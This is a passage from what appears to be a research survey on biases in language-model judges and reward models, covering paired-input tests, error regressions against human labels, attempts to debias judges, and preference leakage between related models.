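| RewardBench 2 model (Llama, 8 billion) | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |

One reward model was twice as sensitive to the changes as the other, but the two were equally accurate, so an accuracy test would not have distinguished them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly warns that a judge's agreement with people can hide its particular biases.

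The last column suggests that bias sensitivity overstates the bias of the better judges. Every change to a pair was meant to favour the worse reply, yet 291 of Claude's verdicts went from wrong to right, so some of the 384 that went from right to wrong probably reflect inconsistency rather than bias. Asking a judge twice about the same unchanged pair would show how often its verdict changes anyway.

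Another weakness of the identity tests is that, if nobody asked, a judge might mark down a reply that begins "I am black" for irrelevance rather than out of bias. Comparing it with a reply that begins "I am left-handed" would help to separate the two explanations. For elicited priors, hiding the feature names or shuffling their descriptions serves a similar purpose to a paired input.

Paired inputs also reveal only the biases somebody thought to test for. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search by having a language model alter replies and look for new biases in the judge. More capable models found more biases, but a model that shares the judge's bias may not recognise it as one.

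### Looking for patterns in the errors

If people have labelled some of the same texts, a researcher can check whether the supervisor's errors depend on the writer or speaker. Ashwin and colleagues did this in an early study of interviews with Rohingya refugees and Bangladeshi hosts. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews, marking, for example, where a parent hoped a child would become a religious scholar. ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models coded the same material using written definitions and four worked examples for each of 19 codes. The researchers also trained a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels.

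They then ran a regression for each model and code to predict the model's error from the interviewee's characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education, income and past trauma. They used an F-test to check whether these characteristics together predicted the errors better than chance. The small classifiers showed evidence of bias in only one of the 19 codes, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The language models showed strong evidence of bias in many of the codes.

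These errors changed the study's conclusions. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did. With ChatGPT's labels, the estimated difference had the opposite sign and was not statistically significant. In ChatGPT's labels, parents whose eldest child was a boy also appeared to express low ambitions more often, but the sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this. This comparison comes close to measuring a transfer effect, because the downstream model (here a regression) stays the same while the source of the labels changes.

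The journal version, which Ashwin and colleagues published in 2025, reached the same conclusion. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) suggests one way such errors could arise. In 19 of the 40 cases where language models and people disagreed most about the quality of interview answers, the interviewee had used unexplained language from a particular culture or setting, such as a Marine's "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). If one group uses more of this language than another, the errors will differ between the groups.

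An error regression can find only patterns linked to recorded characteristics, and it may miss even those if the sample is small. It also treats the human labels as correct. Label-free consistency checks avoid that assumption, but they can't detect a supervisor that is consistently wrong.

### Do repaired judges train better models?

Once a test has found a bias, developers can try to train it out of the judge. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra replies that were subtly wrong but had an attractive feature, such as confident wording, and trained judges to prefer the original good reply. This reduced the bias sensitivity of a small Qwen judge from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the extra replies. For reward models, the extra replies and a new training objective together reduced sensitivity from 33.3% to 12.2% with Qwen, and from 31.2% to 9.3% with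 Llama.

These judges may have learned to penalize the added features rather than ignore them. The repaired Qwen judge was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs, compared with 72.1% of the original pairs. A judge that ignored style should do about equally well on both. But in the style examples used for both training and testing, the added feature was always in the worse reply, so a judge could score well by treating confidence or citations as a sign of error. Adding the same features to the better reply would test for this. The repair also lowered the Qwen judge's score on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, to 49.7%, compared with 53.4% after training without the extra examples.

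In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in three stages. It learned to apply an explicit marking guide, then to prefer judgements that don't depend on order, length or formatting, and finally to give the same verdict whether it scores replies separately or compares them. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% before training. Consistency between separate scores and direct comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so more than a third of the verdicts still conflicted. The consistency test came from the same pipeline as the training data. The main experiments measured agreement and consistency, but not how much each bias had fallen.

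*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a third study, looked for the bias inside the judge. It gave judges the same answers with and without misleading cues. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the score a small Llama model gave it by an average of 1.6 points out of 10. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score slightly.

Xu and colleagues then compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) in cases where a cue had clearly changed the score. Each type of cue tended to shift the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding the shift for a negative cue to the activations for an ordinary answer lowered its score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with such a cue brought the score almost back to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.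 This is good evidence that the direction influences scores, though cues may also affect scores in other ways.

The same directions can also help predict unfair scores. On three benchmarks not used to find them, a simple predictor ranked a random unfairly lowered score as more suspicious than a random fair one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so 63% of the time. Xu and colleagues present the adjustment as a way to study the cause of the bias, not as a remedy, and it requires access to the judge's activations.

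None of these three studies trained another model with the repaired or adjusted judge, so they measured the supervisor's bias but not whether it transfers. An improvement in the supervisor does not always carry over to the downstream model. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of making a supervisor less reliant on misleading clues, using four datasets. Ordinary training on the supervisor's outputs did not reliably pass on the improvement, and in many cases the student relied on the clues more than its supervisor did. Transfer worked best when the two models were similar in size. To test a repaired judge, a developer should therefore train one set of policies with the old judge and another with the new one, then compare what they write.

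### Graders related to the supervisor

The result of that comparison depends on where the reference labels come from. If supervisor A had labelled the comments for the forum's audit, it would have marked many of the harmless dialect comments as abusive, and the audit would have counted flagging them as correct.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that language models favour students trained on their own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students trained from the same base model.

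The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average of the two rates is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this 20% and the corresponding percentage for Gemini's student, so it is also 20% if Gemini favours its own student equally.

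| Pair of supervisors and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, because the measure only detects differences between two judges. If these two have similar preferences, they could both overrate each other's students as well as their own.

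The researchers studied the causes further with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training data:

| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Small model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Model in a different series from the same family | 2.8% |

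The score also depended on how the supervisor was used. It fell to 5.2% when the students had first trained on human-written answers and the supervisor only chose between pairs of replies. Mixing the supervisor's answers with other data also reduced the score, but there was no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier could tell which of three students had written a reply 82% of the time, so the students had apparently picked up distinctive styles. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so some of the preference may also reflect real quality as each judge sees it.

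Another test, which did have human verdicts, used GPT-4 to judge replies from models related to it, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. The rate at which GPT-4 chose the related model's reply when people preferred the other was 17.8 points higher than the rate of the opposite mistake. Telling GPT-4 about the problem didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

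More recent studies have found that models favour answers from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight answers to medical questions. They placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though this includes each model's ranking of its own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excluded those cases and still found a family preference. About 61% of it disappeared after the study controlled for the probability each judge assigned to the text, which suggests that judges favour writing that resembles their own.

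*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested for leakage through training data and did not find it. It trained two small student models on different amounts of Claude-generated data about dental care. If leakage grew with the amount of data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 should have judged the students more and more favourably relative to GPT-6.1 Sol as the amount increased. No measure showed this in both students. But even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so the test would have missed any favouritism that had already reached full strength at that size.

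Keeping the supervisor and related models from grading the downstream model is still safer. *CoEval* (2026) excludes every judge made by the same company as the model under test. That rule isn't enough when one company's model has supervised another's. A Qwen student trained on GPT-4o's answers also needs a judge unrelated to GPT-4o, so developers have to trace where the training data came from. They have another reason to do so, because *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, tended to favour successors that had reused its data or components. An unrelated judge may still share the supervisor's errors, so the final test should include human judgements or measured outcomes.

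### When everyone makes the same mistake

A test that relies on human labels can't detect an error that the human labellers share. Suppose the forum's two supervisors, its human annotators and the people who write the test's reference labels all call the same 15% of harmless dialect comments abusive. Replacing one supervisor with the other changes nothing, so the transfer effect is zero. The classifiers' mistakes also match the reference labels, so the classifiers appear unbiased. Correcting the results with more human labels would only move them towards the same error.

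People may also agree with a supervisor because they have seen its answer. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) gave experts a language model's suggestions as they coded reports of events. The experts used about two-thirds of the suggestions, and 92% when naming the country. Many suggestions were right, and the experts' labels matched more than 55% of them even when the experts had not seen them. But labels made after seeing the suggestions are not an independent check, so people who audit a supervisor should label the texts before they see its answers.

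This precaution doesn't help if they already hold the same belief, so the evidence must then come from elsewhere. The forum could ask fluent speakers of the dialect to write the reference labels. An employer could compare a screening tool's predictions with sales or completed repairs instead of managers' ratings. However, it would have those figures only for the people it hired, and past discrimination may have affected who got the best customers.

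Paired inputs can help detect bias even when nobody has reliable labels. If a classifier flags a comment signed with an Arab name but passes the same comment signed with an English one, it is treating identical words differently, regardless of how annotators would label the comment. But somebody has to think of changing the name, and people who share the bias may consider the difference justified.
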